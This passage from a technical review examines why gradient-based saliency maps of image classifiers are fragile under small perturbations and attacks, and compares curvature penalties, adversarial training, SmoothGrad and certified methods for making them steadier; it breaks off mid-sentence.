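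Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the Hessian to ReLU networks by treating a ReLU's second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. Integrating along a path from one image to another then adds a fixed jump each time the path crosses a border. They illustrate this with a network of two inputs and two units:

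$$g(x) = \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

At $(0.009, -0.011)$, only the second unit is on, the score is 0.0141, and the gradient is $(0.71, -0.71)$. At $(0.009, 0.011)$, only the first unit is on, and the score is the same, but the gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$. On the straight line from the first point to the second, the first unit switches on and then the second switches off. Each switch changes the gradient abruptly, and together they reverse the sign of the second input's importance.

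Only the signs change in these two examples, so taking absolute values would hide the difference. But jumps can also change the sizes of the entries, as in the earlier one-pixel example.

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) report that an image is typically closer to the nearest region border than to the nearest image with a different predicted class. A perturbation can therefore cross the border without changing the predicted class.

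Crossing a single border between a ReLU network's linear regions may change the gradient only a little if the network has many thousands of units. The total change depends on how many borders the perturbation crosses, how large the jump in the gradient is at each one, and whether the jumps point in similar directions. If the jumps are numerous and small, the gradient changes almost as it would in a smooth network with high curvature, so it is reasonable to speak loosely of a ReLU network's curvature.

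Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a limit on the total change in the gradient of a fully connected ReLU network along a path where the score stays constant. The squared change is at most the number of border crossings times $P^2$, where $P$ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, which implies that smaller weights limit the change. But the gradient of such a network is never longer than $P$, so any two gradients differ by at most $2P$. The derived limit is tighter than this only when the path crosses fewer than four borders.

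### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to attack saliency maps in the way others had attacked predictions. Their attack searches within an L-infinity radius for the perturbation that changes the map most without changing the predicted class. They measured change in several ways. One version of the attack reduces the importance of the highest-scoring pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version increases the importance of a region the attacker chooses.

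The search improves the perturbation step by step, which requires second derivatives of the score. Since these are zero in a ReLU network, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. The images they found also changed the maps of the original ReLU network. This supports the idea that the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient add up to something like the curvature of a smooth network.

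The experiment used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with perturbations of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. In one photograph, which the network labelled "trailer truck", the targeted attack moved the map's focus from the truck to a cloud above it.

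Random noise also had a large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 levels, the maps before and after shared on average less than 30 percent of their top 1,000 pixels. They found this for plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures importance against a reference image. Two unrelated maps of this size would share about 2 percent. The curves in the article show that the attacks reduced both top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation much further than random noise did.

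Top-k overlap penalizes small shifts heavily, so the 30 percent figure probably overstates how different the maps look after random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random sign perturbations did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small patches of high importance were sensitive. The shift in the centre of mass best matched the change people perceive, and the attack designed to maximize that shift produced the most visible changes.

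They repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and found the maps harder to change, which they take as support for their argument about the number of pixels. However, the CIFAR-10 network had a different design, and they compared the top 100 pixels of about 1,000 instead of the top 1,000 of about 50,000. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 10 percent under the CIFAR-10 test but only about 2 percent under the other, so part of the difference could come from how they measured overlap.

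Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the entire map. They made a network's map display the words "this explanation was manipulated" with a barely visible perturbation. Their attack keeps the network's output approximately constant, which is a stricter condition than keeping only the predicted class the same.

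They explain this by the shape of the surface formed by all images with the same class score. An attacker can move along this surface without changing the score. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to the surface, so the more sharply the surface bends, the more the gradient turns as the attacker moves. In the two-pixel example above, the surface is the curve $x_1 = -50x_2^2$, which bends so sharply at the origin that a step of about 0.01 turns the gradient by 45 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues use this relation to derive an upper bound on how much an attacker can change a map.

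In both accounts, the problem comes from the network rather than the gradient method, as Ghorbani and colleagues state explicitly. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this when they perturbed 200 ImageNet photographs to attack their plain gradient maps. The same perturbations also considerably changed the integrated gradients, which the attack had not targeted.

### Do smoother networks have steadier maps?

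Something else that tends to occur with high curvature could be causing the fragility. A better test is to reduce the curvature and check whether the maps become steadier. This requires training a new network, so a steadier map explains the new network and doesn't make the original network's map more reliable.

#### Softplus, weight decay and a curvature penalty

In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of reducing curvature. The first is to train the network with softplus instead of ReLU:

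$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a more gradual bend, and a very large $\beta$ makes softplus nearly identical to the ReLU. If softplus with $\beta = 10$ replaces both ReLUs in the $|x|$ example, the gradient goes from about $-0.05$ at $x = -0.01$ to about $0.05$ at $x = 0.01$. The ratio of gradient change to input change falls from 100 to about 5.

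The second is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that smaller weights lower an upper bound on the Hessian. The two techniques interact because a network can compensate for a small $\beta$ by rescaling its weights and still compute exactly the same function, though the trained networks in their experiments did not do this.

The third method adds a penalty on curvature to the training loss $\mathcal{L}_0$:

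$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2$$

$\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass for every input value. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiply it by a random vector, which needs only two backward passes and estimates the norm with an error of about 6 percent.

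One study trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images, and measured the Pearson correlation between the saliency maps before and after. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pixel range, or about 6 brightness levels. The study calls the noisy images "adversarial", but it did not search for the worst perturbation, so the results concern random noise.

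The table compares a ReLU network without any of these measures with a network that has all three. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel value, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the activation functions. All scores are for the strongest noise, and higher is steadier:

| Network | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
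|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| With all three measures | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Every method was steadier on the smoother network, and the least steady methods improved most. This is expected if the network causes the instability. The choice of method still makes a large difference, since LRP on the original network is steadier than the plain gradient on the smoother one.

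The smoother network was also more accurate, at 88.2 percent against 85.8 percent. It would be wrong to conclude that smoothness is free, because weight decay improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to saliency maps. The results for other settings separate the effects. All the networks below except the first use the same moderate weight decay:

| Network | Accuracy | Estimated Hessian norm | Correlation of gradient maps |
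|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | – | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 88.63% | – | 0.45 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 88.84% | 91.7 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ | 88.24% | 17.7 | 0.73 |
| Softplus, $\zeta = 10^{-4}$ | 86.54% | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Softplus, $\zeta = 10^{-2}$ | 82.72% | 0.4 | 0.90 |

The curvature penalty has the clearest effect. Compared with softplus alone, $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ raises the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The strongest penalty lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and its correlation is only slightly higher than with $\zeta = 10^{-4}$. Softplus with $\beta = 10$ barely helps on its own, but $\beta = 1$ reaches a correlation of 0.61 without weight decay or a penalty. Its accuracy is 85.60 percent, practically the same as the ReLU network's. Each setting has only one network, so accuracy differences of a few tenths of a point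 may be due to chance.

The Hessian norm doesn't fully explain how much gradient maps change. One softplus network with strong weight decay has a norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. Another, with no weight decay but a curvature penalty, has a norm of 8.5 and a correlation of 0.84. The second network's maps are much steadier, even though the two networks have similar curvature and their accuracy differs by only about half a point.

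A likely reason is that the Hessian limits the absolute change in the gradient, whereas correlation doesn't depend on the map's overall scale. Strong weight decay shrinks both the gradient and its changes, so the map's pattern gains less stability than the Hessian norm alone would lead us to expect. The stability of a normalized heatmap depends on the curvature relative to the size of the gradient.

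How much softplus and the curvature penalty help also depends on the type of noise. Laplace noise gave results very similar to those for Gaussian noise, even though it produces more extreme values. Both methods helped less with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white. Such large changes to single pixels can move the image well outside the region where the local Hessian is useful for predicting how the gradient changes.

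#### Penalizing the largest eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues tested trained networks against actual attacks. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss instead of the class score. This choice avoids the problem of the zero Hessian in ReLU networks, because the loss includes the softmax step, which is curved even where the logits are linear. They approximate the Hessian by

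$$\tilde{H} = W\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\right)W^{\top}$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits and $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. The formula treats $W$ as constant, so it leaves out the jumps at region borders. The penalty can still reduce those jumps indirectly by making the logit gradients smaller or more alike, but SSR is a less direct test of the border account than its name suggests.

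They compared SSR with two other training methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20. Adversarial training alters the training images to make the network fail and trains it to classify them correctly anyway. IG-NORM penalizes changes in integrated gradients. The scores below are for an attack on the 20 highest-scoring pixels, averaged over 500 images, and the map is the gradient multiplied by the image. Each score is an area under a curve that covers radii from 2 to 16 brightness levels, so a perfect overlap or rank correlation would score 3:

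| Training | Training accuracy | Top-20 overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine distance (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not listed | 0.51 | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| SSR | 81.2% | 0.68 | 2.21 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial | 82.9% | 0.43 | 2.01 | 0.55 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 1.55 | 2.75 | 0.12 |

SSR improved all three scores, though its overlap is still far from 3. Wang and colleagues say it does not significantly reduce accuracy, but without a figure for ordinary training, its effect on accuracy in this experiment is unknown. Tripling the penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy after 25 epochs from 81 to 62 percent and did not make the maps steadier on every score.

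IG-NORM had by far the steadiest maps, but its network misclassified half of its training images. A network that responds weakly to everything can have a very stable gradient, so steady maps are not much of an achievement at that accuracy.

Adversarial training looks weak in this comparison, probably because of the pixel scale. Wang and colleagues used an L2 radius of 0.25 for images with values from 0 to 255. That lets a single value change by a quarter of a brightness level, or each value by far less if the change is spread across the image. Their results were much better when they rescaled the images to values from 0 to 1.

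They also attacked a ResNet-50 that others had trained adversarially on ImageNet with an L-infinity radius of 8 levels. It scored 2.22 on top-1,000 overlap, against 0.73 for the ordinary ResNet-50, and 2.69 on rank correlation, against 1.73.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to protect the prediction, so steadier maps are a side effect. Wang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that this training limits both the size of the loss gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, though they expect the second effect to be much smaller. An adversarially trained network can therefore have steadier maps for reasons other than lower curvature.

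Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They added Gaussian noise to each photograph and measured the rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The average correlation was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks. Since a rank correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03. Their maps after the noise were therefore almost unrelated to the original maps, and the ratio is so large partly because their average was so low.

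Adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 68.86 to 50.94 percent for GoogLeNet and from 75.59 to 56.25 percent for ResNet-50. A comparison limited to images that all four networks classify correctly leaves out those that the adversarially trained networks now misclassify.

Bansal and colleagues also noticed that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks showed recognizable outlines, such as that of a goblet, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Etmann and colleagues found a related pattern on ImageNet in networks trained with a penalty on the loss gradient. The further images typically were from the nearest change of class, the more their gradient maps resembled them. In a linear classifier without a constant term, this distance equals the measure of resemblance. A map that resembles the image is easier to read, but the resemblance doesn't show that the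 map is stable under small input changes.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training can even make maps less stable on one measure. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Adversarial training made the plain gradient maps sparser, with fewer pixels holding most of the importance, and raised their structural similarity (SSIM) under Gaussian noise. But relative output stability, which divides the proportional change in the map by the change in the logits, became worse on all three datasets.

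They then added a block after the first layers that blurs the feature maps slightly, mixes the channels and adds the result back to the unblurred maps. The aim was to remove rapid spatial fluctuations that make the gradient unstable. The table gives relative output stability for plain gradient maps, where lower is steadier, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
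|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 (89.9%) | 13.12 (79.9%) | 11.77 (80.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 (90.9%) | 2.55 (80.5%) | 2.54 (80.8%) |
| ImageNette | 2.74 (96.3%) | 2.88 (70.8%) | 2.77 (66.6%) |

Gaussian blurring improved the score on every dataset, though by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. It also raised SSIM further and kept most of the gain in sparsity, but relative output stability never quite returned to the level of ordinary training. Some other filters did better. A median filter, which takes the median of neighbouring values, scored 10.01 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.55 on ImageNette, both better than ordinary training.

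The worse scores after adversarial training don't necessarily mean the maps changed more. The score divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training makes the logits respond less to a perturbation. If the change in the map halves while the change in the logits falls to a third, the score rises by half. Sparser maps also contain more pixels close to zero, where even a small change is proportionally large. Either effect could raise the score even if the heatmap looked steadier, as the higher SSIM suggests.

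Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to choose the most comprehensible of three gradient maps of the same image. Fifty-eight percent chose the map from the network with blurring, 27 percent the one from adversarial training alone, and 15 percent the one from ordinary training. The students saw only one map of each image from each network, so their answers reflect how clear the maps looked, not how much they changed under noise.

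## Does averaging over noisy copies make the map more stable?

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the image, so unlike training for lower curvature, it doesn't change the network being explained. With infinitely many copies, the averaged map can change only so fast as the image changes, while the plain gradient map of a ReLU network has no such limit. But the limit doesn't constrain the map under perturbations as large as those in typical attacks, and the averaged map describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes.

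This map is the exact smoothed gradient, which experiments can only approximate. It has no sampling noise, so any instability comes from the network and the choice of $\sigma$.

### The gradient of a blurred score

To blur the class score, replace its value at each image with its average over noisy copies of that image:

$$S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

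The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the exact smoothed gradient. Wang and colleagues prove this identity and use it to analyse SmoothGrad's robustness. The identity also holds for ReLU networks, because a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on a region border.

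SmoothGrad therefore gives the plain gradient map of a different classifier, one that averages its class scores over noisy images. Researchers use such classifiers to protect predictions from attacks, a technique called randomized smoothing. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses this connection to study the maps of a smoothed ResNet-50, computing SmoothGrad on the original network instead of differentiating the smoothed one.

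The blurred classifier can assign an image to a different class than the original classifier does. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps on ImageNet when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 percent of the image's pixel range, although the ideal level varied from image to image. For an image that uses the full range, that is roughly 25 to 50 brightness levels, enough to make the image visibly grainy. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for the original class even if the network assigns most of the noisy copies to another one.

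Averaging smooths the jump in the earlier example $f(x) = |x|$, whose gradient changes from $-1$ to 1 at zero. A noisy copy of $x$ is positive with probability $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the smoothed gradient is $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is about $-0.08$ at $x = -0.01$ and 0.08 at $x = 0.01$. Between these two points, averaging reduces the ratio of gradient change to input change from 100 to about 8. Between $-0.001$ and 0.001, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 8.

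Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the identity. In the example, every noisy copy then contributes 1, so the map is 1 everywhere, whereas the gradient of the blurred score at $x = 0.01$ is 0.08. The map is perfectly stable here, but it measures only how strongly the score responds around the image, regardless of direction. It doesn't show that raising $x$ lowers the score on one side of zero and raises it on the other. Taking absolute values after averaging loses only the sign of the final result.

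### How fast the smoothed map can change

Suppose the L2 norm of the gradient never exceeds $G$, and let $\varphi_x$ be the density of the noisy copies around $x$. The smoothed gradients at two images $x$ and $y$ differ by

$$\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) - \nabla S_{c,\sigma}(y) = \int \nabla S_c(z)\,\big(\varphi_x(z) - \varphi_y(z)\big)\,dz$$

If the two images are close together, their clouds of noisy copies overlap almost completely. Gradients in the overlap count towards both averages and cancel, so only the part that doesn't overlap can make a difference:

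$$\big\|\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) - \nabla S_{c,\sigma}(y)\big\| \le G\int |\varphi_x - \varphi_y|\,dz = 2G\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|x-y\|}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|$$

The last step holds because $\Phi$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The smoothed map therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most about $0.8\,G/\sigma$, however abruptly the original gradient jumps. For $|x|$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, this bound is 7.98, and the ratio found above is 7.97. The bound also holds if we take absolute values before averaging, since they don't change a gradient's norm. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove the slightly looser bound $G/\sigma$ in a different way.

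Wang and colleagues derive a different limit, $2F/\sigma^2$, where $F$ is the largest absolute value the score can take on any input. Their limit works for probabilities, which never exceed 1, but usually not for the logits of a ReLU network, which can grow without bound as the pixel values do. If we cap $|x|$ at 1 to make it bounded, their limit for $\sigma = 0.1$ is 200 instead of 8. Their limit is lower than the other one only when $\sigma$ exceeds about $2.5\,F/G$.

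They also give a condition on $\sigma$ for SmoothGrad to be more robust than the plain gradient map. For a neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ in which the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, it is

$$\sigma > \sqrt{\delta F / L}$$

Quadrupling the radius therefore doubles the noise required. But the condition compares two upper bounds, and the map with the lower bound can still change more. For the capped $|x|$ at $x = 0.2$, the values $\delta = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ meet the condition. The plain gradient is constant in this neighbourhood, but the smoothed gradient changes by up to about 0.006 because some noisy copies land beyond the kink at zero.

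Yeh and colleagues prove that the Max-Sensitivity of a smoothed map is at most the average Max-Sensitivity of the original maps across the noisy neighbourhood. Smoothing spreads the instability at a region border over the surrounding images, so maps become much more stable for images close to the border. They may become slightly less stable for images further away, which the bound allows.

#### Two restrictions on the limit

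The limit applies to the raw map, before normalization. In the $|x|$ example, the smoothed gradient still changes sign at zero, so scaling it to unit norm brings back the jump from $-1$ to 1. Smoothing helps a normalized map when some of the gradient is consistent across the neighbourhood. The earlier two-input, two-unit network has gradients of $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ at two nearby points. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes these to about $(0.74, -0.04)$ and $(0.74, 0.04)$. The distance between the unit-norm maps falls from 1.41 to 0.12 because averaging nearly cancels the gradient for the second input while keeping the gradient for the first.

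The limit is also useful only for very small perturbations. Two gradients with norms of at most $G$ can't differ by more than $2G$, so the linear limit adds information only when the L2 distance between the images is below about $2.5\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.15$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that distance is 0.38, which is a quarter of a brightness level per value when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image. If SmoothGrad is stable under larger perturbations, that must be because of how the particular network's gradients vary.

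### Does SmoothGrad smooth, or does it add higher derivatives?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy in a Taylor series around the original image and average the result. Odd powers of the noise average to zero. In compact notation, the even ones give

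$$\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) \approx M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Delta^2 M_c(x) + \dots$$

where $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives with respect to every pixel value. Seo and colleagues find no term in this series that corresponds to smoothing. They conclude that SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient map plus a series of higher-order derivatives, and they conjecture that such derivatives are related to what makes an explanation sensible.

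For a smooth network, however, the added terms are themselves the smoothing. Suppose the gradient along one pixel fluctuates as $\sin(kx)$. Each application of $\Delta$ multiplies it by $-k^2$, so the series becomes

$$\sin(kx)\left(1 - \frac{(k\sigma)^2}{2} + \frac{(k\sigma)^4}{8} - \dots\right) = \sin(kx)\,e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$$

Averaging shrinks a fast fluctuation with $k\sigma = 2$ to about 14 percent of its size, while a slow one with $k\sigma = 0.2$ keeps 98 percent. The series produces this damping only when its terms are summed. The series and the blurred score are two ways of writing the same average, and the only conflict between them is whether that average should be called smoothing.

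The series describes ReLU networks less well. Inside a linear region, all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series predicts that SmoothGrad changes nothing. For $|x|$ at $x = 0.01$, it gives a smoothed gradient of 1 instead of 0.08. Seo and colleagues defend assuming smoothness because networks can approximate any smooth function, but that doesn't make a given ReLU network smooth. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute the series for a real network, so they could not test it directly.

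Still, the expansion shows that SmoothGrad's averaging removes fluctuations in the gradient but not a steady trend, even a steep one. In the earlier two-pixel example, $S = x_1 + 50x_2^2$, the gradient is $(1, 100x_2)$, whose second derivatives are all zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns exactly the plain gradient, however large $\sigma$ is. The Lipschitz limit doesn't apply here, because the gradient grows without bound and so has no finite $G$.

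### Is the smoothed map still faithful?

Whether smoothing makes a map less faithful depends on what the map should be faithful to. Yeh and colleagues compare the map with how the model responds to substantial changes in the input, and find that smoothing can make the map more faithful by this measure.

They illustrate this with a function of two features whose gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow stripes. At $(20, 11.9)$ the function is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which implies that the second feature has no effect. But raising that feature to 15.9 raises the function to 18. The gradient averaged over a large neighbourhood is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts the increase of 2. The averaged gradient is therefore more faithful, and it is also steadier because it is nearly the same everywhere.

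Their general result is an upper bound on the infidelity of the smoothed map. It is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original maps in the neighbourhood. $C_1$ is small when the model's response to a substantial change is about the same throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the errors of the maps. $C_2$ is at most 1, and smaller when the errors at different noisy copies have opposite signs and cancel. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, for example, infidelity falls by at least 37.5 percent relative to that average. Yeh and colleagues state the condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below $1/4$, so the bound needs the stricter condition.

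They tested this on 50 images per dataset, averaging 200 copies of each with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per value instead of Gaussian noise. Each cell gives the score without and with smoothing, and lower is better for both measures:

| Dataset and map | Max-Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient × input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
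| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Averaging greatly improved both sensitivity and infidelity for the plain gradient on MNIST, but it didn't change sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and barely changed infidelity on ImageNet. The benefit also depends on the amount of noise. When Yeh and colleagues increased the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

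#### Distance from the plain gradient

Ye and Farnia measure error differently, as the L2 distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient map of the same network. By this standard, the plain gradient is perfectly faithful and smoothing can only add error. They prove an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values. No bound proportional to $\sigma$ can hold for every image in a ReLU network. For example, if a network computes $|x|$, its gradient just to the right of zero is 1, but its smoothed gradient there is close to 0, however small $\sigma$ is. In Ye and Farnia's experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error rose steadily with $\sigma$.

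In their study, smoothing improves stability across training sets, not across small input changes. They trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' maps of the same 512 test images, using 100 noisy copies of each image and a $\sigma$ of 15 percent of the pixel range. Smoothing made the maps more alike, but they remained mostly different. The average SSIM rose from 0.163 to 0.227, and the Jaccard index of the top 500 pixels rose from 0.061 to 0.122, compared with about 0.005 for two random sets of pixels.

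Ye and Farnia's trade-off is consistent with the result of Yeh and colleagues, because a smoothed map can be further from the gradient at one image but closer to how the model responds when the image changes substantially. Ye and Farnia suggest smoothing less to find out why a network misclassified an image and more to discover general patterns in the data.

#### Losing fine detail

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe smoothing as a low-pass filter, which weakens fast fluctuations more than slow ones, as in the sine example. They measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, the average spatial frequency in the map weighted by power. A grainy map has a high expected frequency and a blurry one a low one. They call the mismatch between a method's maps and the plain gradient maps the explanation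 gap, and estimate it by the absolute difference in expected frequency. The averages below cover 1,000 images and are multiplied by 10,000:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with softplus, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

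SmoothGrad removed about 27 percent of the expected frequency in the small ReLU network, 6 percent in ResNet-50, and almost none in the transformer. The softplus network's plain maps were less complex than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad maps and had no gap, but they explain a different network.

These numbers are weak evidence of a trade-off because the measure guarantees one. Whenever a method lowers expected frequency, the gap is by definition the size of that reduction. Expected frequency also ignores location, so two maps that highlight opposite corners of a photograph can have the same expected frequency and therefore a gap of zero.

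### Attacks on smoothed maps

To change a SmoothGrad map, an attacker has to find a single perturbation that changes the gradients of many noisy copies in similar ways. The attack in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* does this by moving as many of the noisy copies as possible towards a decision boundary. It assumes that the attacker knows the random noise in advance.

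Wang and colleagues attacked plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps separately, with perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Both maps were multiplied by the image, and SmoothGrad used 50 copies. The table shows their results for the attack on the highest-scoring pixels. As before, a perfect overlap or rank correlation would score 3, and a lower cosine distance means a steadier map:

| Dataset | Map | Top-k overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
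|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| Flower | Plain gradient | 0.97 | 2.26 | 0.53 |
| | SmoothGrad | 1.72 | 2.31 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | Plain gradient | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| | SmoothGrad | 1.38 | 2.08 | 0.49 |

On ImageNet, SmoothGrad nearly doubled the overlap and almost halved the cosine distance. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, and rank correlation got worse. The greater improvement on ImageNet may be due to stronger noise, because Wang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 20 percent of the pixel range for ImageNet and 10 percent for the other two datasets. Even on ImageNet, the overlap was only 1.38 out of 3, so the attacker still had a lot of influence over the map.

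Attacks aimed at the plain gradient map also transferred less well to SmoothGrad than to integrated gradients. This matters in practice because attacking the plain gradient takes much less computation than attacking the average of 50 gradients.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with another method that needs no retraining, which smooths the map by replacing the ReLUs with softplus only while computing the gradient. They prove that the two methods are related for a single unit. Averaging a ReLU's on-off gradient over bell-shaped noise turns the step into a gradual rise, much like the gradient of softplus. For $|x|$, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and softplus with $\beta = 16$ both reduce the ratio to about 8. In their experiments, the two methods produced about equally robust maps, which were substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed maps, even when the attack targeted the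 smoothed map itself. Softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

*On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022), a broader evaluation, found that smoothed maps were better than plain gradient maps in some settings and worse in others. Smoothing protected mainly against additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel value. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the smoothed maps.

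The Lipschitz limit helps explain why non-additive changes are a problem. Shifting an image slightly, for example, is hard to notice but can be a large change in L2 norm. If a sharp black-and-white edge runs the full height of a 224-by-224 colour image, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 672 values by 1, for an L2 distance of about 26. Changing every value by 8 brightness levels gives a distance of only about 12. Noise added independently to each pixel doesn't average over shifted images, so it offers no particular protection against shifts.

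### Certified maps

A certificate proves that some property of the map holds for every perturbation within a stated radius. A failed attack can't prove this, because a stronger one might succeed. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, obtained certificates for a variant of SmoothGrad by adapting the mathematics of randomized smoothing.

Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, changes each noisy copy's gradient map before averaging. It sets the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top tenth, to 1 and all the others to 0. The average for pixel $i$ is then the share $p_i$ of noisy copies in which that pixel is among the most important. If the image changes by an L2 distance of $\delta$, the new share $p_i'$ must satisfy

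$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) \le p_i' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

As with the Lipschitz limit, the reason is that the clouds of noisy copies around the two images overlap. Pixel $i$ is therefore certain to stay ahead of pixel $j$ as long as

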